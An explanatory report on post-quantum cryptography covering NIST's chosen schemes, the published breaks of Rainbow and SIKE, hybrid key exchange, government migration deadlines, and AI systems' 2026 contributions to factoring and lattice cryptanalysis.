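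HQC plays a similar role for key agreement. Its main rival, BIKE, was another code-based scheme and was smaller, but of the two, only HQC had a proven limit on how often decryption fails. This matters because attackers can use failures to recover the key. Classic McEliece, a third code-based option, is based on a 1978 system that has survived decades of attack almost unchanged, but even its smallest public key is about a quarter of a megabyte. NIST trusted its security but saw no urgent need for a standard, because it didn't expect many people to use the scheme.

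Falcon has been slow to become a standard. Unlike Dilithium's, its signatures fit in a single internet packet, but signing uses floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement safely. In 2025, Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* described the draft standard as basically written and awaiting approval. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a status page last updated in June 2026, still listed the standard as in development.

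NIST also began a new search for signature schemes in 2022, mainly to find some that do not use structured lattices. Nine candidates remained as of 14 May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). Only one, HAWK, uses lattices (*NIST Narrows the Field*, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that NIST expects this round to take about two years.

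### Rainbow

Rainbow was one of three finalists for signatures. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had proposed it in 2005, so it was about as old as learning with errors. Its public key is a list of quadratic polynomials in many variables. To sign a message, the signer finds inputs for which the polynomials produce the message's hash. This is very hard for random polynomials, but the signer has constructed these so that they all equal zero on a large secret set of inputs that is closed under addition. Anyone who finds one non-zero member of this set can remove the outer layer of the system, and at the smallest security level the rest is easy to break.

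Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, found a quick way to get that first member. For a quadratic polynomial P and a fixed x, the expression P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y) is linear in y. If P(y) is y², for instance, it equals 2xy. Linear equations are easy to solve, and Beullens used them like this:

1. Pick x at random.
2. Look for a hidden input y that makes all the linear expressions zero. For the version that Beullens broke, such an input exists for about one x in 15.
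3. Use the linear equations to eliminate most of the 96 variables. This leaves 63 quadratic equations in 31 unknowns.
4. Solve those with standard software, which takes about three and a half hours on a laptop. If there is no solution, try another x.

Fifteen attempts take about 53 hours against the smallest parameters from the contest's second round. The team had since enlarged those parameters slightly, and Beullens estimated that breaking the new ones would take 2⁸ times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. The attack on the new parameters takes about 2⁶⁹ gates, compared with 2¹²⁷ for the best earlier attack and the 2¹⁴³ that category 1 requires. The larger versions remained impractical to break but fell well short of the security their categories require.

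An earlier attack by Beullens, at the start of the third round, had already removed 20 to 55 bits of security from Rainbow, but its team argued that the parameters still met NIST's requirements. GeMSS, the other candidate based on quadratic equations, suffered a severe attack in the same round, and NIST dropped both schemes.

### SIKE

SIKE got further than Rainbow. NIST advanced it to a fourth round on 5 July 2022, attracted by its small keys, but a paper showing how to break it was online by 30 July.

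SIKE relied on isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that preserve the addition of points. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each follows a secret path of isogenies and publishes the curve where it ends. To compute a shared key, each must then apply their own secret path starting from the other's curve. They can't do this with the curve alone, so each also publishes where their own path sends two agreed points.

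Castryck and Decru, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, used those extra points to recover Bob's path. (SIDH, from 2011, is the key exchange on which SIKE is based.) Their method relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997:

1. Guess the first few steps of Bob's path.
2. Use the published points to glue two elliptic curves together into a two-dimensional surface, and follow a chain of maps from that surface to others.
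3. Check the surface at the end. If the guess is right, Kani's theorem says that it splits back into two elliptic curves. A wrong guess almost never leads to such a surface, because only about 10 in every p surfaces split, and p is a number of at least 434 bits in SIKE.
4. Keep the right guess and move on to the next steps.

Searching for the whole path at once would take exponential time, but this test lets the attacker confirm it piece by piece. The first version of the program broke SIKE's smallest parameters in 62 minutes on one processor core, according to a passage from the paper quoted on NIST's mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022). An improved version took ten minutes. The largest parameters, which should have been as hard to break as 256-bit AES, took three hours and fifteen minutes. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reported that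 the program took under five minutes to solve a smaller challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

The general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves is as hard as it was before. SIKE relied on an easier problem, in which the attacker also gets the images of the two points. The evaluators knew this was a possible weakness. Alagic and colleagues mention attacks that used the points against variants of the scheme, "although there has been no impact on SIKE itself", and say that SIKE needed further study. Isogeny schemes that don't publish such points survived, and one of them, SQIsign, is among the nine signature candidates still under review.

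### Eight days in April

In April 2024, four months before the standards came out, Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. It described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors when the errors are very small compared with the modulus. The algorithm would also have found fairly short vectors in every lattice, through Regev's reduction. Chen noted that it would not work on the NIST schemes, because their errors were too large relative to the modulus. But cryptographers had believed that no quantum algorithm of this kind existed, and improvements might have followed.

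Eight days later Chen announced that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in the ninth step, where the algorithm was supposed to extract equations about the secret from its quantum state. Chen didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the main claim. Learning with errors was then as secure as it had been at the beginning of the month, but for a week nobody could say so with confidence.

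### What years of attack are worth

Rainbow was 17 years old when Beullens broke it, and SIDH was broken at 11. Learning with errors is now 21, and that difference is too small for its age alone to be reassuring.

A scheme's age is a poor measure of how much work people have put into attacking it. According to Beullens, researchers actively studied attacks on Rainbow in its early years, progress seemed to stop after 2008, and the NIST contest revived interest. So for a long stretch of its 17 years, Rainbow looked stable partly because few people were working on it. Lattices have been studied much more continuously. NTRU, the oldest of the lattice candidates, dates from 1996 and remains unbroken despite many advances in attacks.

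SIKE is a more worrying case, because the theorem used to break it was already 14 years old when its designers proposed the underlying key exchange. Cryptographers had studied the scheme with the tools they knew, but the theorem came from a different part of mathematics, so more years of the same kind of study might not have helped.

Fifteen candidates reached the third round of the contest, after NIST and outside experts had spent more than two years eliminating weak ones. Within about two more years, three of the fifteen had suffered devastating attacks, which gives a rough base rate of failure for vetted schemes. All seven lattice schemes survived, but this is weaker evidence than seven separate successes, since the same attacks apply to all of them. A breakthrough against one would probably weaken the rest, much as Shor's algorithm broke RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves together.

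Progress against lattices and codes has been slow, which is somewhat reassuring. The main attack on code-based schemes dates from 1962, and Alagic and colleagues describe the effect of all later improvements as fairly modest. New lattice attacks during the third round put Kyber slightly below its security targets, but only if we ignore the resources an attacker needs to access memory. This slow progress is evidence that the key sizes will withstand gradual improvements in known methods, but much weaker evidence that they will withstand a new idea. Factoring methods had also been improving gradually before 1994, and nothing in that record suggested that Shor's algorithm was coming.

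There is good evidence that ML-KEM can resist ordinary computers for the next several years, but the evidence that it can resist quantum computers for decades is much weaker. Fewer people have looked for quantum attacks, and they have had no large quantum computer to test their ideas on.

Security proofs need the same scrutiny. During the third round someone found a flaw in the reduction for SPHINCS+, a scheme chosen for its conservative assumptions, and the scheme's designers had to repair the proof. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) asked the contest's mailing list on NIST's behalf for attacks on the new signature candidates and for errors in their security proofs.

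### Hybrid schemes

A user who doesn't fully trust any one problem can combine two. In a hybrid key exchange, the two sides run, say, an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM, then hash both results together to get the key, so an attacker has to break both. If someone had combined SIKE with an elliptic curve in this way, then after the attack of July 2022 they would still have had the security of the elliptic curve, the same as before they added SIKE.

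Security also depends on how the two keys are combined. Suppose the two sides add the keys k₁ and k₂ from the two exchanges, and an attacker who can break the first exchange wants to read a particular message. The attacker replaces the first ciphertext with a new one that contains a known key, k₁′, and leaves the second unchanged. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker can request the decryption of this altered pair, which is k₁′ + k₂. Subtracting k₁′ gives k₂, and adding k₁, which the attacker gets by breaking the first exchange, gives the original key. Hashing the two ciphertexts along with the two keys prevents this, because the altered pair then produces an unrelated result.

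In a hybrid with ML-KEM, an elliptic curve protects traffic if someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, as happened to SIKE, but only until large quantum computers arrive. Someone who records the traffic today could then break the curve with Shor's algorithm and ML-KEM with the new attack. For secrets that must last for decades, it makes more sense to combine ML-KEM with a post-quantum scheme based on different mathematics, such as HQC or Classic McEliece. FrodoKEM would be a less useful partner because it also relies on lattices. It would help against an attack that exploits ML-KEM's structure, but a general advance against lattices would break both.

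CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, recommends hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. It also recommends cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system around it. Combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve adds little data, because the curve's public values are only 32 bytes long. A second post-quantum scheme adds thousands of bytes or more to each new connection, and another program that could contain mistakes. A hybrid signature is two signatures on the same document, and the verifier must reject the document unless both are valid, because otherwise a forger would need to break only one of the schemes.

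## Why does replacing the old systems take decades?

NIST thinks post-quantum algorithms could take 10 to 20 years to reach all the technology now in use, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). NIST published one of them, ML-KEM, in August 2024, and the following April it became part of OpenSSL, the free library that does the encryption in much of the internet's software. But organizations still have to find where they use the old algorithms, wait for their suppliers to support the new ones, and replace equipment that can't be updated. Until they do, switching off an old algorithm will cut off whoever still depends on it.

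### How the deadlines moved

In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would soon begin moving to quantum-resistant algorithms. It had spent years urging suppliers to adopt elliptic curves, and it now advised those who hadn't switched to save their money for the next transition. The notice set no deadline and named no replacement, because NIST's contest to select one had not begun.

The first target dates came in 2022. In May, a presidential memorandum told federal agencies to remove "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035" (quoted in Moody, 2023, *NIST PQC The Road Ahead*). In September, the NSA published CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for national security systems, which include military and intelligence networks. New equipment for those systems must generally support the listed algorithms from 1 January 2027. It makes sense to start with purchasing rules because a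 router bought in 2026 may still be running in 2035.

NIST's schedule applies to everyone who follows its standards. The draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) would have deprecated weaker keys such as RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallowed all RSA and elliptic curves after 2035. Users may keep a deprecated algorithm at their own risk. The final version of October 2026 deprecates every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). This is better because, under the draft, people had a reason to move from RSA-2048 to RSA-3072, which does little against a quantum computer.

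Other governments have chosen similar dates. In March 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre set targets of 2028 for finding what needs replacing and planning the work, 2031 for finishing the most urgent replacements, and 2035 for finishing the rest. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists the UK among countries with 2028 to 2030 milestones for making critical government systems safe, but the UK's 2028 date is only for discovery and planning. Australia aims to finish everything by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) covers 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier dates.

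The United States brought its own dates forward in June 2026 with Executive Order 14412. Reports disagree about the deadline. Johnson (2026), in *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work*, gives 2030, as does Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*, while Coker writes of a 2031 deadline. The text of the order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), contains both dates, and an implementing memo by the White House budget director, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, adds a third:

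| Systems | Key agreement | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | end of 2030 | end of 2031 |
| Federal contractors covered by a planned rule | end of 2030 | end of 2030 |
| Other civilian federal systems | 2035 | 2035 |
| National security systems | NSA's schedule | NSA's schedule |

The contractors' date isn't binding yet. The order directs officials to propose a rule by 19 December 2026, and read literally, that rule would make contractors replace their signatures a year before the agencies they work for do. The 2035 date isn't firm either, because Vought's memo lets agencies consider risk and what suppliers are selling by then. But the memo also extends the 2030 and 2031 dates to any other system with highly sensitive data, and it repeats the 2022 goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible while moving that goal's date from 2035 to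 2030.

Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October 2026, to submit their plans. The plans had to align with NIST's transition report, but the final version of that report came out five days after the plans were due. According to Coker, NIST wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin".

Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft each aim to complete their migration by 2029. Cloudflare made its target date earlier because of advances in quantum hardware and software. These companies run their own data centres and write much of their own software, so they have fewer people to wait for than a government department does.

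### Key exchange went quickly

The web's key exchange has changed much faster than the official schedules require. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, switched on post-quantum key agreement by default in October 2022. According to InfoQ (2025), 29% of the human web traffic it handled used the new method at the start of 2025, and more than half did by the end of the year. PPC Land puts the share at 52% in November, counting only connections that use TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web traffic. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the growth to browser updates. Google turned the method on in Chrome in 2024 and Apple followed in its autumn 2025 software, so a few companies made the decision for billions of people.

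Nearly all of these connections use a hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM. The exchange involves only the browser and the server. The browser sends a public value for each method in its first message. A server that supports both responds using both, and one that doesn't can use the elliptic curve alone.

Even this change broke some connections. ML-KEM's public key makes the browser's first message too long for a single network packet, and some servers and firewalls dropped the connection because their programmers had assumed the message would always fit in one.

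The 52% also overstates how much traffic is safe from harvesting. It counts connections between browsers and Cloudflare, but Cloudflare often fetches the page from the website's own server, and that second connection may be protected only by elliptic-curve cryptography. Cloudflare began publishing data on these connections in *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (February 2026). Both measurements mostly exclude email, private company networks and machines that communicate only with other machines.

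### Signatures did not

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found in 2026 that suppliers were shipping post-quantum key exchange but lagging on signatures (Ivezic, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, 2026). This is partly because signatures seem less urgent, since they hide no data that an attacker could record now and decrypt later. Post-quantum signatures are also much larger than the ones they replace. The table gives sizes in bytes, and those for RSA and ML-DSA come from slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026).

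| Scheme | Purpose | Public key | Ciphertext or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 (elliptic curve) | agreeing keys | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | agreeing keys | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ECDSA P-256 (elliptic curve) | signatures | 64 | 64 |
| RSA-3072 | signatures | 384 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-44 | signatures | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 | signatures | 2,592 | about 4,600 |

A web connection needs one key exchange but several signatures. A website proves its identity by sending a certificate, a statement of its name and public key signed by a certificate authority. That authority usually has a certificate too, signed by a "root" authority whose key the browser already has. The operators of two public logs also sign promises to record the website's certificate, and the server signs the connection itself. That makes five signatures and two public keys.

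The signatures and public keys that a server sends at the start of a connection take up 448 bytes with 256-bit elliptic curves and 14,724 bytes with ML-DSA-44. A server normally sends about ten packets, or 14,600 bytes, before it waits for an acknowledgement, so the new signatures and keys alone would often add a round trip. A user with a good connection would barely notice the delay, but a website that loses customers with every extra tenth of a second has little reason to switch before it has to.

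Google and Cloudflare have been testing a way to send less data. The certificate authority arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top, which browsers download in advance. A website sends a short list of hashes to prove that its certificate is in the tree. For a batch of a million certificates, the list has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. This looks promising, but it requires redesigning how authorities issue certificates as well as changing the algorithm.

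Some other uses have less room for larger signatures. Regenscheid mentions GPS signals and messages between vehicles. A car that broadcasts its position ten times a second would have to send 24,200 bytes of signatures a second instead of 640. The system that looks up internet addresses has a similar problem, because its answers usually travel in single packets of about 1,200 bytes, half the length of one ML-DSA-44 signature. Cloudflare's public lookup service can now check such signatures, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238*, but this protects only domains whose owners use them.

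A new certificate chain also needs more people to cooperate. The root authority has to create a new key in secure hardware, pass an audit, and persuade browser and operating system makers to include the key. Those makers then have to get the update to users. A phone that no longer receives updates will never trust the new root.

### Finding it, buying it and reaching it

An organization can't replace cryptography that it doesn't know it has. A network scan shows which algorithms a server offers, but not which ones a supplier built into a door lock, a printer or a backup system. *White House Memo Urges Federal Agencies to Prepare for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022) describes a November 2022 memo that ordered US government agencies to start making inventories. Nearly four years later, Vought's memo still includes inventory in the first phase, set for 2026 and 2027.

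GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a federal audit of 24 agencies, checked for three kinds of preparation and found that no agency had fully carried them out. It attributed this to a shortage of cryptographic expertise, a lack of processes for making inventories and estimating costs, and missing plans for testing. The public report appeared in October 2026, but GAO had issued the original, sensitive version in September 2025, before the executive order, so agencies may have improved since then.

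Suppliers could help by listing the algorithms in each product. The order requires CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to publish the minimum contents of such a list, called a "cryptographic bill of materials", but not until March 2027. Agencies are supposed to be running pilot projects only a few months later.

Most organizations buy their cryptography as part of other products, so they also have to wait for their suppliers to update it. The final *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) divides the affected technology into network protocols, software libraries, hardware, certificate systems and applications. An application usually can't change until its library does, and the library's developers need to know how the protocol will use the new algorithm. US agencies must also use cryptographic modules that an accredited laboratory has tested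 and NIST has validated, a process that often takes more than a year. The order directs NIST to speed up this process.

Hardware is the hardest part to replace. Many chips check a signature on their own software each time they start. The factory makes the code and public key for this check permanent so that attackers can't change them, but then the owner can't either. Industrial controllers, electricity meters and satellites can run for decades, and sending a technician to each one may take longer than designing the replacement. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that as recently as December 2026 the NSA was warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

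Old equipment is sometimes more capable than its owners expected. Johnson reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, has begun running post-quantum encryption on existing employee identity cards. Vought's memo says agencies should prioritize replacing or shutting down systems that can't support the new algorithms.

### What happened with SHA-1

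The replacement of SHA-1 gives some idea of how long a migration takes when nobody doubts that it's necessary. Certificate authorities used SHA-1, a hash function, when signing certificates. A forger who can produce a harmless certificate and a fraudulent one with the same hash can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other.

- **2005:** Wang, Yin and Yu showed how to find two messages with the same hash in about 2⁶⁹ operations, when it should have taken 2⁸⁰.
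- **2006:** NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010. It later allowed them until the end of 2013.
- **2014:** Most secure websites still used it. Google announced that Chrome would start to show warnings about their certificates.
- **2016:** Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for the public web.
- **2017:** Chrome began rejecting them in January. In February researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first actual pair of files with the same SHA-1 hash.
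- **2022:** NIST announced that SHA-1 should disappear from all remaining uses by the end of 2030.

SHA-1 took 12 years to leave the public web and will have taken at least 25 to leave everything else. The web finished barely in time, and might not have if browser makers hadn't threatened to scare visitors away from websites that still used SHA-1. Government deadlines had already passed with little effect. Hardware also caused trouble. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay discovered that thousands of its card terminals accepted only SHA-1, and it had to ask for an exception to the ban on new SHA-1 certificates.

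Replacing SHA-1 was easier than the post-quantum migration, because its successor, SHA-256, had been a standard since 2002, three years before the attack, and its hashes are only 12 bytes longer. If the post-quantum migration takes as long, counting from the 2024 standards, the web will finish in 2036 and everything else in 2049. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, and governments have started earlier this time and set firmer dates. But 2035 still looks optimistic for equipment outside browser makers' influence.

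### Agility and its price

Governments want the next replacement to be faster, so they recommend cryptographic agility. NIST adds that systems should stay secure and keep running during the change. In practice, an agile system reads its choice of algorithm from a settings file instead of having it built in, uses message formats with room for longer keys, and can store several kinds of keys. Vought's memo asks agencies to make all their systems agile in this way.

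Cryptographic agility costs money long before anyone needs it. Engineers have to build and test options that may never be used, and leave spare memory in devices where memory is expensive. Agility also depends on routine administrative work. *State of Crypto Agility 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a survey by Sectigo, a company that sells certificates and tools for managing them, in which only 4% of organizations said they had fully automated their certificate management. Sectigo has an interest in a low figure, but an organization that renews certificates by hand will find it hard to replace them all in a week.

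A system that supports several algorithms can also be tricked into using the worst of them. This is a downgrade attack. In the 1990s, US export rules limited many products sold abroad to 512-bit keys, and some servers still offered that option long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers exploited it in an attack called Logjam:

1. A browser sends a server a list of the algorithms it supports. The attacker intercepts the list and replaces it with a request for the old export version of Diffie-Hellman.
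2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs its reply. The signature doesn't cover the name of the algorithm, so the browser takes this for ordinary Diffie-Hellman with an unusually short prime.
3. The attacker computes the discrete logarithm. After about a week of preparation for a commonly used prime, each connection takes around a minute.
4. With the resulting key, the attacker forges the messages that should have revealed the tampering, and can then read the traffic.

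Both the browser and the server supported far stronger keys, and would have used them if no one had interfered. TLS 1.3 prevents this interference by having the server sign the whole negotiation, including the browser's original list of supported algorithms. Vought's memo advises agencies to ensure that devices can be configured to use only acceptable algorithms. This defence is more general, but it gives up some of the flexibility that agility was meant to provide.

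Some designers avoid negotiation. WireGuard, a popular program for private networks, uses one fixed set of algorithms, so an attacker has nothing to downgrade. If one of the algorithms fails, every user has to install a new version. WireGuard's key exchange relies on an elliptic curve, so its users now face that problem unless they share an additional secret key in advance. A fixed set makes sense for software that updates itself every month, but it's a bad choice for a device that will spend twenty years in a substation.

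Certificates have a downgrade problem that signing the negotiation doesn't solve. Suppose a bank gets an ML-DSA certificate, and browsers accept both ML-DSA and elliptic curves. An attacker with a quantum computer can break the elliptic-curve key of any certificate authority that browsers trust and sign a false certificate in the bank's name with it. The bank is therefore no safer than before, although it now has to send larger signatures. Browsers could remember that the bank used ML-DSA before and refuse anything weaker, but that wouldn't protect a customer on a first visit. Full protection comes only when browsers reject the old certificates from every website, including those that haven't replaced theirs.

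## What changed when AI systems began finding the attacks?

Governments planned the post-quantum migration around an attacker with a quantum computer. In the second half of 2026, AI systems began finding attacks on the same kinds of mathematics, and at least one of those attacks runs on machines many companies already own.

An AI system that looks for attacks runs on ordinary computers, so it belongs to the class of adversaries that the old guarantees already covered, whereas Shor's algorithm enlarged that class. A person could in principle have found the same attack. But the evidence for a hardness assumption is that capable people have looked for an efficient algorithm and failed, and their failure is weaker evidence once an AI system can search faster than they did.

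Phillip Rogaway's *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006) points out that no hash function can meet a definition of security that rules out very short programs that print two messages with the same hash. For SHA-256, two such messages must exist because there are more messages than hashes, so a very short program that prints them must exist too. People trust SHA-256 because nobody knows such a program, and human ignorance was a reasonable measure of security while humans did all the searching.

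The events of autumn 2026 differ in what they mean for people who use encryption, though news coverage often ran them together. In September, AI agents made a known attack more efficient. In October, an AI model refuted a famous hypothesis without putting any key at risk. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices that gives attackers no advantage at the sizes in use. In December, the US government revealed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on today, and the public still doesn't know how serious they are.

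### Cheaper factoring

A company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of challenge numbers to measure how well people could factor. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest one publicly factored had 829 bits. PostQuantum.com reported two new records in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with Devin, the company's coding agent. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

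Nobody had to discover a better way to factor. The number field sieve, the best published method for numbers this large, has a standard formula for how its running time grows. It leaves out some smaller terms, but it gives a rough idea of how much work each size takes:

| Size of N | Work compared with the 829-bit record |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 |
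| 2,048 bits | 230 billion |

Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of graphics chips in their data centres. This fits the table, in which breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the September record. NIST stopped allowing new signatures with keys of that size after 2013, but many internet domains still use them to sign email. Breaking RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as the September record, and better programming will not make up that difference.

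A security level measures how many operations an attack takes, not the expertise needed to organize them. Adapting factoring software to new hardware is specialist work, and few people had a reason to do it. This gave some protection to keys that were only slightly too large to factor, but AI agents have removed much of that protection.

### A hypothesis that failed at impossible sizes

The October result was purely theoretical. It concerned the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z" can all be met at once by setting each letter to true or false. With n letters there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. When each condition involves three letters, researchers had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ steps, which is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that any algorithm for this three-letter version must take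 exponentially many steps, so even 2^(n/log n) would be too few for large n. Their proposal became known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

One of OpenAI's models disproved ETH, as people call it for short, and the company made the result public on 26 October. The model's algorithm takes subexponential time to count all the combinations that meet the conditions. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own parameters to calculate how large the input must be before the algorithm improves on trying every combination. The main version is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A better version in an appendix is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so the algorithm is no improvement on exhaustive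 search for any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Many theorems have the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then no algorithm can solve this problem faster than ...". Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer show that the problems are hard. Some concern lattices. In 2017, Bennett, Golovnev and Stephens-Davidowitz showed that, under the hypothesis, finding the exact nearest lattice point takes exponential time. Cryptographers never used such results to choose key sizes, because their systems depend on approximate versions of the problem and they estimate key sizes from known attacks.

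CIRG mentions recent attacks that use the refutation against structured lattices and run in slightly subexponential time on ordinary computers. If these attacks call OpenAI's algorithm as published, they have the same threshold and are just as useless in practice.

The refutation is more interesting as evidence about expert opinion. Complexity theorists had built on the hypothesis for 27 years, and some of them will now wonder which of their other working assumptions an AI system could overturn. But the hypothesis was unusually easy to refute, because it ruled out even the slightest asymptotic improvement, including one from an algorithm that nobody could ever run. The claim that a particular 3,072-bit key is safe for ten years is much harder to refute. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, mentions speculation that AI systems may soon settle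 whether P equals NP, that is, whether satisfiability has a *polynomial*-time algorithm. The October result doesn't answer that, because a subexponential algorithm can still be far slower than any polynomial-time one.

### A symmetry in HAWK

Anthropic's models had worked on lattices before November. HAWK, the only lattice scheme left in NIST's search for additional signature schemes, keeps a transformation between two lattices secret. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry of the lattice would reduce finding the key to finding a short vector in a lattice of about half the dimension. They said this did not yet affect HAWK. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found the symmetry that the attack needed.

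SIKE had failed in a similar way, when Castryck and Decru noticed that a theorem from 1997 applied to it. In both cases much of the mathematics was already published, but someone had to connect it to the right scheme. AI systems that have read most of the literature may be particularly good at making these connections, which would threaten any scheme that remains unbroken mainly because experts in the relevant fields haven't shared their work with each other.

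*Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes a second result by the same model, an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. The full cipher remains unbroken, but cryptographers study weakened versions like this to see how much margin it has.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published a collection of results about lattices discovered with unreleased Claude models. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The computing resources it needs depend on the size of each square block in ML-KEM's table of equations (n = 256) and on the *rank*, the number of blocks along a side (2 in the smallest version).

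If the rank stays fixed while n grows, the algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning slower than any polynomial but far faster than the exponential time that cryptographers had expected. With that constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the numbers look like this:

| n | n^(log n) | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
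| 512 | 2⁸¹ | 2⁵¹² |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on assumptions that favour the attacker. The alarming figure of 2⁶⁴ steps for ML-KEM assumes that the constant in the exponent is 1. The factors missing from the table must in fact multiply that exponent of 64 by well over 15. The older attacks on the smallest ML-KEM take roughly the 2¹⁴³ gates that NIST requires for category 1, so at this size the new method is far worse than those it was meant to improve on, and cryptographers call such algorithms *galactic*.

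Making the blocks of a lattice system bigger adds less security against the new attack than it once seemed to. Going from n = 256 to n = 512 would once have seemed to double the exponent of the attacker's cost, but against the new algorithm it increases the exponent by only about a quarter. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and adds more blocks instead, with a rank of 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level. This works well against the new attack, because the attack's cost grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. That growth also supports CIRG's advice to use the highest security level that each application can handle.

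Other systems do increase n. FN-DSA, the signature standard that NIST is still preparing, uses n = 512 or 1,024. Ryan points out that both values are still much smaller than those at which the attack gives any advantage. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, commonly uses a single block with n in the tens of thousands. CIRG's figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so people who run homomorphic systems need an estimate for their own parameters.

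Aaronson (2026) wrote *Now It Can Be Told* a few hours before the papers on the result appeared, and concluded that some of the main systems people had been adopting "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". Years earlier he had asked why NIST accepted structured lattices when larger keys would have avoided the risk ("why dance on the ledge?"), and he felt vindicated. After seeing the paper, he added an update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), saying that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the required computation grows with the rank.

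The update is closer to the truth than the original verdict. Koblitz and Menezes complained for years that designers used asymptotic proofs to reassure people about keys that the proofs didn't cover. Using an asymptotic attack to frighten people about keys it doesn't reach would be the same mistake. Aaronson was still right about where the danger lay. The attack exploits the same extra regularity that made ML-KEM small and fast, and until November part of the case for structured lattices was that nobody had found a way to exploit it.

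CIRG expects improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will ever make the standards easier to break. Ryan advises people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake made in a hurried change is a bigger risk than the attack. Neither recommends going back. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs 6.5 billion of its hardest gates, or about 2³³, so a user who returned to RSA to escape a quantum attack needing more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far easier to attack with a quantum computer.

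### What the papers did for plain lattices

Anthropic also reported that its models had failed to find a better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, where every equation is independent. Other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical foundation for unstructured systems. CIRG regards all this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems can resist quantum computers.

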